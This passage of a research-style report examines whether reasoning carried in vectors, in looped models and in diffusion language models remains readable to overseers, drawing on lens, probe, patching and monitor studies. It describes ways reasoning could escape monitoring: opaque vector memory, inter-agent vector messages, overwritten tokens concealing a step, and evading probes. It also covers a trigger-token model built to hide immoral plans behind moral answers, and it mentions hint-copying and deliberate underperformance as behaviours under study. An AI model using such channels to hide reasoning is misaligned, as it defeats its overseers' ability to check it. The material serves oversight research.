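Latent feedback builds such a route into the model from the start. The model still picks a token at every step, but its next input contains more than that token. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, write the rule as:

uₜ = eₜ + W · rms(hₜ₋₁)

Here uₜ is the new input, eₜ is the embedding of the token the model just generated, and hₜ₋₁ is the top-layer hidden state that produced that token. The function rms rescales the hidden state to a standard size, and W is a learned weight matrix.

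The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines the hidden state with the token's embedding by multiplication instead of addition. The hidden state supplies the content, and the embedding controls how much of each number in the hidden state gets through. Wang and colleagues chose multiplication because they worried that a model could learn to ignore a hidden state that was added, although they saw no sign of this in small tests.

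**Training takes several passes.** An ordinary transformer trains on all positions in a text at once. The text is already known, so the model can predict the hundredth token without waiting for its prediction of the ninety-ninth. Latent feedback prevents this because the input at position 100 includes the top hidden state from position 99, which depends on the one from position 98, and so on back to the start. Training the model exactly as it will run would mean processing every text one token at a time.

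Both groups avoid this by running the whole text through the model more than once. The first pass uses ordinary embeddings and produces an approximate top hidden state at every position. For the second pass, they shift these states one position to the right, combine them with the embeddings, and run all positions in parallel again:

uₜ (next pass) = eₜ + W · rms(hₜ₋₁ (this pass))

In the second pass, position 100 receives a state from position 99 that was computed without feedback. In a third pass, it would receive a state that included feedback from position 98. Each pass extends the chain by one position. If the states stop changing between passes, they have reached the values that token-by-token processing would have given. In practice, this takes only two or three passes, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it happens so quickly.

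The number of passes used in training still affects stability. Wang and colleagues used one pass for 75 percent of their training batches and two for the rest, and found that the feedback became unstable when it ran longer than it had in training. Using three passes in just 3 percent of batches fixed this.

The two methods also differ in how training affects the vectors, which could affect how readable they are. Wang and colleagues let errors in later passes change how the model computes the states it feeds back, so training directly shapes those states to be useful at the next position. Huang and colleagues block this, so training can change how the model uses a state it receives but doesn't adjust the state itself to be more useful. Their vectors might therefore stay closer to ordinary hidden states, which would help existing tools, but neither paper tests this.

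For John's problem, a model with latent feedback could write exactly the same steps as an ordinary one. But the hidden state fed back with "1200" might also contain the plan to divide by 20, or even the final answer. The written steps could therefore be correct and still have played little part in producing the 60. Wang and colleagues report that their models often write shorter reasoning, as we would expect if the models did some of the reasoning in the vectors.

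An overseer could test this by changing "1200" to "1300" as the model writes it, while leaving the hidden state alone. A model that relied on the text would divide 1300 by 20 and answer 65. If it still answered 60, it probably didn't use the written number. This wouldn't prove that the answer came through the fed-back vector, because the model could have worked it out again from the question or taken it from its cache. A second test that replaced the vector and left the text alone would help separate these explanations.

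Replaying a saved transcript also takes more care. The fed-back vectors depend only on the text so far, so the same model can rebuild them by processing the text one token at a time. But the full-bandwidth transformer normally uses feedback only for the text it generates, not for the prompt. If an overseer pastes in a saved transcript as a prompt, the model will process its earlier reasoning without feedback and may continue differently. For an accurate replay, the overseer has to record which tokens the model generated and process those with feedback.

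### Memories and messages in vectors

The same change can happen between separate runs of a model. Many AI agents keep text notes for later sessions. Redwood Research describes a possible alternative, an opaque memory bank, in which a model stores some of its hidden states and receives them as input later. Suppose a model working on John's books saved a vector that encoded their total page count, 1,200. A week later, someone asks how long the books would take at 30 pages a day, and the model answers 40 days. The log would contain the question and the correct answer, but the page count would not appear anywhere in the text.

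The recurrent memory transformer of 2022, which Hao and colleagues cite, already tried a version of this within long documents. It processes a text in segments and passes vectors from each segment to the next. Redwood considers opaque memory somewhat less worrying than Coconut, because the model would use it less often than at every reasoning step. But the longer timescale creates a problem for investigators, because a vector could affect an action months after the model stored it, and the transcript of that action wouldn't contain the cause.

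A model's weights can also serve as memory. In test-time training, the model adjusts its own weights while it works, so what it read earlier can change how it processes what comes later. The simplest versions train the model only to predict the text it is reading. Redwood is more concerned about versions in which the developer also trains the model to make these updates as useful as possible for the rest of the task. A model could then learn to store notes in its weights that nobody can read.

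Agents that work together could also send each other vectors. In a 2023 experiment, Pham and colleagues had language models debate by exchanging embeddings instead of words. For John's problem, one agent could work out the number of pages and pass its hidden state to another, which would do the division. An overseer could still record which agent contacted which, and when. These exchanges would be easiest to set up among copies of the same model, because different models usually represent information differently.

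A developer could allow agents to reason in vectors but require them to communicate and keep notes in text. Investigators would then have a readable record of everything that passed between agents or from one session to the next. But they couldn't compare a message with the reasoning behind it, so a misleading message would be harder to recognise.

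## Can reasoning in vectors still be read?

An overseer can apply the logit lens to any fed-back vector to get a list of tokens. The list is useful only if the model relies on the vector for its answer and the tokens match what the vector contributes. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with small models and short problems. They could often recover the steps of a calculation, but this may depend a lot on how they had trained the models.

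### Does the model use its vectors?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion). Each model produced six vectors before answering. To find out how many it needed, they ended the reasoning early, after zero to five vectors, and checked when the answer stopped changing. They did the same with models that wrote out their steps. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that each model needed.

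| Task | Base model | Written steps | Coconut's vectors | CODI's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | GPT-2 | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| Word problems | Llama | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| ProsQA puzzles | GPT-2 | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| ProsQA puzzles | Llama | 75% | 0% | under 1% |
| PrOntoQA puzzles | GPT-2 | 47% | 0% | under 1% |
| PrOntoQA puzzles | Llama | 55% | 0% | under 1% |

The puzzles use made-up categories and rules such as "every bompus is a wumpus". Hao and colleagues had used the same kind of puzzle to argue that Coconut explores several paths at once. But the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* similarly reports that a Coconut model got 96.6 percent right with no vectors, because it had learned to extract the answer directly from the question.

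Coconut had looked better than models that answer immediately because it had also trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this advantage by training single models that could answer immediately, reason in writing first, or reason in vectors first. On ProsQA, a separate GPT-2 model that had never seen written solutions scored 76.0 percent, while the combined Coconut model scored 94.2 percent whether it reasoned in vectors or answered immediately. Decoding the vectors would tell an overseer little about how the combined model solved the puzzle, since it could solve it just by processing the question.

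On word problems, stopping early did change the answers, so the vectors contain something to decode. Even there, the effect of the vectors on the combined models' accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 5.9 compared with answering immediately, while writing out the steps added 9 to 30 points. Much of the research on reading vectors therefore concerns models that gain little accuracy from them.

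### Recovering the steps of a calculation

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for the correct solution in the vectors. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to a Coconut model, "3" and "10" ranked highly for the first vector, "30" for the second, "5" and "8" for the fourth, and "40" for the fifth.

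To check this over many problems, a program took the ten highest-ranked tokens for each vector. It then worked backwards from the final answer, searching for each step's numbers at positions before that step's result. It ignored operators such as "×", which rarely show up in the vectors.

When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, the program found a complete valid solution 65 percent of the time, or 93 percent when it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found one only 8 to 17 percent of the time without numbers from the question and 65 to 71 percent with them. Those models mostly stored the results of steps, such as 30 and 40, but not the numbers that went into them. An overseer can fill in the missing numbers for simple arithmetic, but this would be harder if the question didn't contain them.

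A long enough list of tokens would contain almost any solution by chance, so the researchers also searched for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions appeared in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. When a model answered incorrectly, the correct solution still appeared 24 to 36 percent of the time, but the vectors represented a wrong one more strongly.

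An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method that doesn't need it. The method takes the highest-ranked whole number for each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and runs the model again. If the 30 in Carmen's problem comes from 3 × 10, changing three crosswords to six should change the 30 to 60.

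The method tries three such changes for each step. For correct answers from the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found a full chain of steps 93 percent of the time if one of the three changes had to work as predicted, and 67 percent if all three did. For incorrect answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. A failure to find a chain could therefore warn an overseer that the answer may be wrong, but it also leaves the overseer without an explanation when one would be most useful. The method also did up to 49 points worse on the larger Coconut model, though about equally well on both CODI models.

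The researchers chose problems for this test that were easy to decode. They kept 460 of 1,319 because their method needs every number to be different and to take only one token.

### Does changing a vector change the answer?

A lens can find a number in a vector even if the model never uses that number. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) explains that in looped models, a high score shows that a state is aligned with a value, but not that later computation depends on it. Changing the question doesn't show whether the model uses the number either, because it changes everything the model computes.

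Activation patching, a more direct test, replaces a vector in one problem with the vector from another and leaves the question unchanged. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe earlier experiments that used this method on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B and confirmed that the model needed the intermediate results in its vectors. In three-step problems, the third vector held the first result and the fifth held the second.

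Suppose a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The results are 8, 16 and 24. Replacing the model's vector for 16 with an average vector from other problems whose second result was also 16 did not affect accuracy. Replacing it with a vector for a different number lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes gave the answer that fitted the new number, such as 8 + 20 = 28 when the new vector stood for 20. This happened much more often than after a random replacement, though the rate was still not very high. The question was still in the model's input, so the model could partly recalculate the original result.

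Longer calculations are harder to follow. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) applied the logit lens and probes to CODI models solving problems in which each step depends on the one before. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, these tools found the intermediate results in problems with fewer than three steps but did not find the middle ones in longer problems. The model also calculated the last step at the answer position, after the vectors had ended. It may have found a shortcut, or it may have stored the middle results in a form the tools couldn't detect. In either case, an overseer would have a partial record with no indication of what is missing.

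### Detecting reliance on a hint

An overseer may not need to read every step if they can tell whether the model did something it shouldn't, such as taking an answer from the user instead of working it out. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers immediately, one that writes out its steps, a CODI model and a SIM-CoT model.

They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A case counted as hint-following only if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to work out what the model would have answered without it. All the hints were correct. With wrong hints, the monitor could have caught nearly every case by comparing the answer with the hint, because the models rarely arrive at the same wrong answer on their own.

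The original models didn't follow hints reliably. CODI's accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 55.5 to 30.7 percent when the question included the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all four versions to use hints and saved copies that did so at different rates. This made the comparison fairer, but hint use learned this way may be easier or harder to detect than hint use that develops without such training.

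They scored the monitors by **AUROC**, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen hint-following case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. The text monitors were language models trained to recognise hint-following from the monitored model's ordinary output, a logit lens reading of its vectors, or the text from SIM-CoT's decoder. The probe combined hidden states from several layers at the answer.

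In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the type of data the monitors were trained on, and the second is for a new dataset. The first figures were calculated by adding the reported drops to the second figures, so they could be off by 0.01 because of rounding. GSM8k and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, ECQA contains common-sense questions, and SIQA contains questions about social situations.

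| Model | What the monitor read | GSM8k → SVAMP | ECQA → SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Answer text | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer text | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
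| CODI | Logit lens text | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer text | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit lens text | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Probing the hidden states at the answer position was the most reliable method overall. A model that calculates 60 and one that copies 60 from the user write the same text, but the two processes can leave different traces in the hidden states. Every model also has an answer position, however it reasons. Ferreira and colleagues found that the probe relied mainly on the answer token itself.

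This is good news for oversight, but it is weak evidence that latent reasoning can be read. The probe worked at least as well on the model that doesn't reason, so it was probably detecting signs of copying when the model answered. A plan formed in a model's vectors might leave no such signs in a harmless-looking answer.

On math problems, written reasoning often revealed that a model had followed a hint, because the reasoning contradicted the answer. For example, a model might miscalculate 1200 ÷ 20 as 50 and then answer 60, as the user had suggested. The answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79 percent of hint-following cases and 4 percent of the others. The logit lens could recover similar evidence from vectors because the important steps end in numbers, and many numbers have their own vocabulary entries.

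On common-sense questions, reasoning can support almost any option. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in only 26 percent of hint-following cases, compared with 7 percent of the others. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-following cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The monitor could therefore use contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, but the models' own reasoning seldom contradicted their answers.

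Decoding didn't help with these questions. SIM-CoT's decoder started every line with "People", and the logit lens produced mostly short fragments or the same pattern. The vectors may have contained little to find, since other experiments suggest that models don't need them for such questions. But in mathematics too, the decoder's output was repetitive and noisy, even though training had rewarded it for writing out the steps, and the ordinary logit lens gave a monitor better text.

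**Unfamiliar data.** On the new arithmetic problems, most monitors lost little, but decoded vectors lost most of their advantage over the answer alone. For CODI, the logit lens text scored 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the answer alone. Results were much worse on SIQA, where the probe on SIM-CoT fell to 0.53. That is barely better than guessing and below the 0.63 from flagging every answer that matched the hint. A probe that works on an overseer's test questions may therefore fail when people use the model for other tasks.

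### Detecting a harmful plan behind a harmless answer

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a Coconut version of GPT-2 whose vectors should contain immoral reasoning even when its answer is harmless. The training data presented everyday moral choices, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. When a question included a special "arming" token, the model was meant to learn the immoral reasoning but still answer morally. A "release" token allowed an immoral answer only if the arming token was also present.

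| Tokens in the question | Moral answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 94.2% |
| Arming only | 91.7% |
| Release only | 93.8% |
| Both | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish questions with both tokens from questions with only the release token, which the model answers differently. Ramjee then tested whether the same probes could distinguish questions with only the arming token from ordinary questions, when the model's answers to both are nearly always moral. AUROC was 0.951 on the first of six vectors and fell with each vector, to 0.651 on the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral early on and suppressing it later.

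A simpler explanation is that the probe may partly detect the arming token, since the two groups differ by that token in both training and testing. The token's influence could also fade from one vector to the next. The release token alone barely moved the vectors, which is some evidence against this explanation because it shows an extra token doesn't always change them much. A better control would be a token that strongly affects the reasoning in a harmless way.

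If Ramjee is right, an overseer who checks only the last vector would miss most armed cases. Overseers would need to monitor the early vectors as well as the answer position that worked best for Ferreira and colleagues.

### Looped models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, with an ordinary one. Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and runs all 48 of its layers four times. Its training rewarded correct predictions at the end of every loop. Huginn's training varied the number of loops and rewarded only the final output. For each model, the paper measures how often the logit lens's top token matched the next token the model wrote.

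| Model and position | Match with the next token |
|---|---|
| Ouro, end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Ouro, middle of a loop | 1–7% |
| Huginn, repeated layers | 15–25% |
| Ordinary transformer (Qwen3.6-27B), middle layers | at most 9% |

Wang and Reid describe Ouro's states as "readable exactly where training made them readable". Huginn's states may be somewhat readable throughout because the number of loops varied, so its final layers had to work with states from many stages.

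The J-lens, Anthropic's refinement of the logit lens, could find ideas within Ouro's loops, but only when fitted to the right target. Wang and Reid used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". A lens fitted to the model's final output gave only punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses fitted to the end of each loop found words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. An overseer using only the first lens would have concluded that those loops contained nothing of interest.

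The choice of lens matters for Huginn too. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* describes a state from an arithmetic problem that the logit lens decoded as "unity" and "friendships". Passing the same state through the model's two closing layers first gave "6", "5" and "1". At an earlier point in the loop, the plain logit lens gave the better reading. Wang and Reid found that a J-lens fitted to a given loop could read only the previous two loops or so.

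Looped models may also be readable because they so far do little hidden reasoning. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examined eight of them. In six, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens were already the model's final choice after the first loop. Huginn was slower, needing 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90 percent of its tokens. The top token switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones.

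Even Huginn doesn't seem to keep a long private chain of thought. The model receives the question again at each loop. When Wang and Reid swapped in a different question partway through, the answer switched to the new question in all 30 tests, even when the swap came after 12 of the 16 loops. Information from the old question faded within about two loops. Huginn appears to keep recalculating from the question instead of building on a long series of earlier results.

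### Latent feedback

The clearest case of a model reasoning in vectors comes from Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*. They started with an ordinary model of 4.2 billion parameters and gave it a second running vector, which every layer can read and add to. At the end of each token, the model passes this vector to the next token. The change added only 2,752 parameters, and the model could use the vector after about 5 billion tokens of further training.

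To test for hidden reasoning, Cai and colleagues trained one copy on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced 25 to 90 percent of the reasoning. They then gave it questions with varying numbers of fillers and made it answer immediately. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21 percent with no fillers to 40 percent with about a thousand. A standard model with the same training gained nothing from fillers. The copy's gain disappeared when the researchers set the carried vector to zero at the filler positions.

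A chain-of-thought monitor would see only the question, a thousand fillers and the answer. The experiment shows that the carried vector matters, but not what it contains. There is some reason to try a lens on it, because in the basic design the layers write the same material to both vectors in different proportions. In the filler test, however, that material first went through a separate learned transformation. The model's output layer also reads only the original vector, so training never directly pushes the carried vector to correspond to words.

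Wang and colleagues, by contrast, feed back the same top state that the full-bandwidth transformer uses to choose its token, and they reward correct predictions on every training pass. Their vectors are therefore more closely connected to the vocabulary. A developer could consider this difference when choosing between two designs that both keep a written chain of thought.

### How far do these results carry?

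Most of the decoding experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, six vectors and problems with a few steps. An agent planning a long task might need thousands of vectors for ideas with no short name, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it. The good results for numbers don't show that a lens could find such an idea, and the results for common-sense questions are discouraging.

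There are still reasons to think that reasoning in vectors can be read. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude from several kinds of probe that latent vectors contain compressed but faithful versions of the reasoning. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, a blog post on CODI, found that a tuned lens fitted to the model's vectors did worse than one fitted to ordinary text. This suggests that the vectors stay close to the hidden states of text tokens, but the cause could also be a lack of data, since each problem provides far fewer vectors than tokens. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, an opinion piece, argues that vectors could be easier to interpret than text because each one holds a whole thought. That would help only if an overseer could recover the whole thought, which a list of separate tokens often won't capture.

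The pessimistic view is that these models' reasoning can be read only because of how they were trained. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may be an artefact of this training, and that the logit lens may not work on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. Results from Ouro support this concern, since the logit lens works well on it only at the points where training required its states to predict tokens.

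Reinforcement learning could further loosen the connection between vectors and the vocabulary. If a developer rewards only correct answers, a vector that stores a result in an unreadable form works as well as one that points to "30", and better if it also leaves room for something useful. The reward would not favour vectors that correspond to words. Ferreira and colleagues list this as an open question and warn that a model may learn to evade a probe if developers train the model against it.

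Reasoning in vectors could remain readable, though the available evidence suggests that this depends on training. Huginn was never trained on written versions of its loops, yet its states are easier to read than the middle layers of an ordinary transformer. Developers might be able to preserve this readability by continuing to reward readable states during reinforcement learning, but a state could satisfy that reward and still carry other information.

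Researchers could test this now. Cai and colleagues trained their model with 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and it stayed ahead of the standard model. Researchers could save copies of the model throughout a longer run and apply the same lenses, probes and patches to each. If the lens readings got worse while patching still changed the answers, the model would still be using its vectors, but we could no longer describe them with tokens from its vocabulary.

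## What happens to oversight when a model writes by diffusion?

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes how such a model is trained and how it generates text. In training, a fixed procedure gradually corrupts a piece of text until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. To write something new, the model starts from fresh noise and removes it over many steps.

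A model that writes from left to right fixes each token before it starts on the next, so its chain of thought records the order in which it worked. The finished text from a diffusion model doesn't record this order. The type of diffusion determines whether an overseer can at least read everything passed between diffusion steps.

### Three kinds of text diffusion

**Masked diffusion** uses a special blank token as its noise. Most open diffusion language models are based on it, including LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training hides a random share of the tokens in a text and has the model guess them from the rest. To write, the model starts with only blanks. At each step it guesses every missing token at once, keeps some of the guesses and blanks out the rest. If the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, an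 early draft might be "A ___ has ___ legs".

Only tokens pass between these steps, so an overseer who saves every draft has everything the model carried forward. The longest unreadable computation is therefore about as long as in an ordinary transformer.

**Continuous diffusion** works on embeddings instead. The 2023 model Plaid adds numerical noise to a text's embeddings and learns to remove it, so its intermediate states are vectors, not text. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), one reason this is hard to do well is that real tokens occupy a tiny part of the space of possible vectors, and the process can drift far from any of them. The nearest token is then close to arbitrary. An overseer who tried to read a half-finished vector by looking up its nearest token would have the same problem.

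**Mixed designs**, such as CADD and DiffusionGemma, pass both tokens and vectors from step to step. Of these, researchers have studied DiffusionGemma most closely for oversight.

### One step of DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, a finished model that writes from left to right. DiffusionGemma works on a block of 256 tokens called the canvas. It processes the prompt, then fills the canvas with random tokens from its vocabulary and sets a vector at each position to zero.

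At the start of a step, a small network adjusts each position's vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token there. The sums pass through the layers. Attention is bidirectional, which means that each position can use every other position on the canvas, including later ones. The model then produces logits for all 256 positions and computes new vectors from them:

S = softmax(logits) · W_E

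W_E is the embedding matrix, so each row of S is a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, much like the inputs in soft thinking. Before the softmax, the model divides the logits by a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. It then draws a candidate token at each position and selects which candidates to keep.

Suppose the canvas had only five positions and the model was answering the question about the spider.

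| Most likely tokens | Entropy | Token in the next draft |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | A |
| spider | 0.02 | spider |
| has | 0.03 | has |
| eight (60%), 8 (40%) | 0.67 | violin |
| legs | 0.05 | legs |

The sampler accepts positions in order of entropy, lowest first, as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1. When it reaches the number of legs the spider has, the total is 0.11, so it puts a random token there, in this case "violin". But the vector at that position still contains the model's guess, as 0.6 × e("eight") + 0.4 × e("8"). An overseer who saved only the draft would see "violin" and miss the guess.

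A blank in a masked model shows that a position is undecided, but a random token looks like one the model chose. Google DeepMind states that DiffusionGemma uses random tokens, which is easy to overlook because some descriptions call it a masked model.

The sampler selects tokens again at every step, so the model can withdraw a token it accepted earlier. Sampling stops when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the model's top guesses haven't changed since the previous step. This takes about 12 steps on average, with a limit of 48. The finished canvas then joins the prompt and can no longer change, and the next canvas starts with random tokens and empty vectors. Only text passes from one canvas to the next, so the vectors can't carry a hidden line of reasoning beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

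### How long is the unreadable path?

Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide transparency into two parts. **Variable transparency** is whether we can understand snapshots of the model's internal state. **Algorithmic transparency** is whether we can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. In the spider example, we need variable transparency to know that a vector stands for 60 percent "eight" and 40 percent "8", and algorithmic transparency to know whether "legs" led the model to "eight".

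Opaque serial depth, the longest computation between readable points, depends on variable transparency. The researchers calculated upper bounds for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

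Computation can run unobserved through all 48 steps if nobody can read the states between them, but through only one step at a time if the states are readable. The 48-step figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the unobserved stretch to about a third.

The totals also include some depth that isn't real. Gemma 4 31B is larger than the 26B model, yet its bound is only 13,750. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, and the program that calculates depth counts the sorting that sends tokens to the right experts, although the model later undoes this sorting. DiffusionGemma has the same experts, so the ratios are more informative than the totals.

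### What do the vectors contain?

The evidence for the lower figure comes from two experiments. In one, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors and measured how much worse the model performed. They kept the probabilities of the most probable tokens at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The altered vectors contain only the chosen tokens and their probabilities.

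The researchers tested the altered model on coding problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It did as well as the original when it kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and also when it kept only tokens with a probability above 3 percent. The even spread is unlike anything the model saw in training, so if anything the test should exaggerate the damage. But these results are averages over benchmarks, and the researchers leave open whether the model needs what they removed for particular problems.

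In the other experiment, they checked what the leading tokens were. They ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and let it use all 48 steps. At every step and position, they compared the leading tokens with the finished text. A token counted as explained in any of these cases:

- It was the final token at that position.
- It was the final token at another position up to ten places away.
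- It was close in meaning to one of those tokens, which meant being among its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding matrix.

With the 3 percent threshold, more than 85 percent of tokens fell into one of these groups even in the first steps. The vectors mostly contain guesses about the text the model is about to write. The top-eight rule did worse, particularly in late steps, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven may be harmless noise, but an overseer couldn't rule out that they meant something.

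Matching the final text is only a rough test of whether a token is readable. A readable intermediate result, such as the 21 in a longer calculation, would count as unexplained if it never appeared in the answer. The researchers' summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, suggests that some of the unexplained tokens are intermediate results or guesses at other ways to phrase the sentence. The groups can also include chance matches, because common words such as "the" will often turn up within ten places anyway. A comparison with unrelated texts would help estimate how many matches are due to chance.

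A developer could turn the first experiment into a safeguard by applying the 3 percent cut whenever the model runs. The list of tokens and weights would then be a complete record of each vector, without lowering performance on the benchmarks tested. But even eight tokens for each of 256 positions over 12 steps comes to about 25,000 tokens for a single canvas, and Engels and colleagues warn that monitoring the intermediate states would be expensive in practice.

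These results concern the vectors at the end of each step. The researchers had trouble getting the logit lens to work on the middle layers within a step. They don't know why, but they suggest trying the tuned lens. The vocabulary is therefore good for describing what passes between steps, but perhaps not the computation inside them.

### Can a monitor still do its job?

Engels and colleagues also ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the public part of OpenAI's monitorability suite. They gave the monitor the chain of thought and the answer but none of the intermediate drafts. The two models got similar scores.

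The comparison uses only six of the suite's 12 public tests. These involve hints, a suggested opinion, and problems that require a known theorem. Five tests were left out because at least one of the models barely reacted to the change in the prompt. A sixth, which checks whether a model lies about having read a missing chart, was left out because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The excluded tests include the one for deliberate underperformance, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a monitor would catch a model that was trying to deceive it.

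DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were also shorter in every test, which complicates the result. Shorter chains are generally harder to monitor, so the model might have scored higher if its chains had been as long as the other model's. Its chains may be shorter because of training, since Google DeepMind reports that reinforcement learning made the model's outputs more concise.

DiffusionGemma was probably easier to monitor because its chains of thought spanned many canvases, which it writes from left to right. A monitor could follow the reasoning from one canvas to the next much as it would follow an ordinary chain of thought. Nobody has yet measured monitorability on problems that the model solves within a single canvas, where it can work in any order.

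To gather the missing evidence on deception, the researchers propose fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to plan during its denoising steps and keep the plan out of its answer. An overseer could then check whether the intermediate tokens reveal the plan.

### Reconstructing how the model reached its answer

Even if every vector is readable, an overseer may not know which parts of the canvas influenced which others. Engels and colleagues still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable left-to-right models. Their case studies show how the finished text can mislead.

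**Answers that change after the reasoning.** The researchers asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 4, its leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 counted. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. The reasoning produced the answer written above it, which can't happen in an ordinary model, but the finished text looks the same in both cases.

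The intermediate drafts can also show when the model's stated reasoning played no part in its answer. If the model settled on an answer in the first step and spent ten more writing a persuasive explanation, it probably didn't use that explanation to reach the answer. The model sometimes fails to correct an early answer, especially when a correction would shift all the words that follow.

A diffusion model can roughly settle the length of its answer before it settles the words. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model had after one step assigned a probability close to 1 to every position beyond 55 being empty. The finished answer was 50 tokens long. An overseer can estimate the length at any step by adding up each position's probability of not being empty.

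Code shows a similar pattern. In one example, the model wrote the function's name and the marks around the code first, then the main loop, and only later the variables and comments above the loop. A comment that seems to state the code's purpose may therefore be a description the model added after writing the code.

The model may predict that a word will appear before it predicts where. When it wrote a function to check for balanced brackets, it gave "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions at once. The researchers call this token smearing. They didn't see it when the model continued a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before and so couldn't be guessed in advance.

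Whole sequences can overlap too. Early in the problem about squares, the model gave about equal probability to two versions of the text, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. The words after the answer were in slightly different positions in each version, so an overseer looking at the leading tokens would see two sentences mixed together. So far, the researchers have found this only where the versions differ in spacing. They looked for cases where the model held two sequences with quite different meanings and found no convincing evidence of any.

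The most important case for oversight is when a model uses a token in a calculation and then overwrites it, so that it doesn't appear in the final text. In one task, DiffusionGemma had to write a number sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of earlier ones, but with "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the Fibonacci sequence itself, 13 would become "1Gold", but a model still needs the 13 to work out that the next term is 21. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do this task without a chain of thought.

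The finished text contains no trace of the 3. The task explains why it is missing, and anyone could work out what it was in this case. But a model could in principle use the same procedure to conceal a step. An overseer could see the digit in the intermediate drafts but would have to guess it from the final text alone.

### How much does the order of the drafts reveal?

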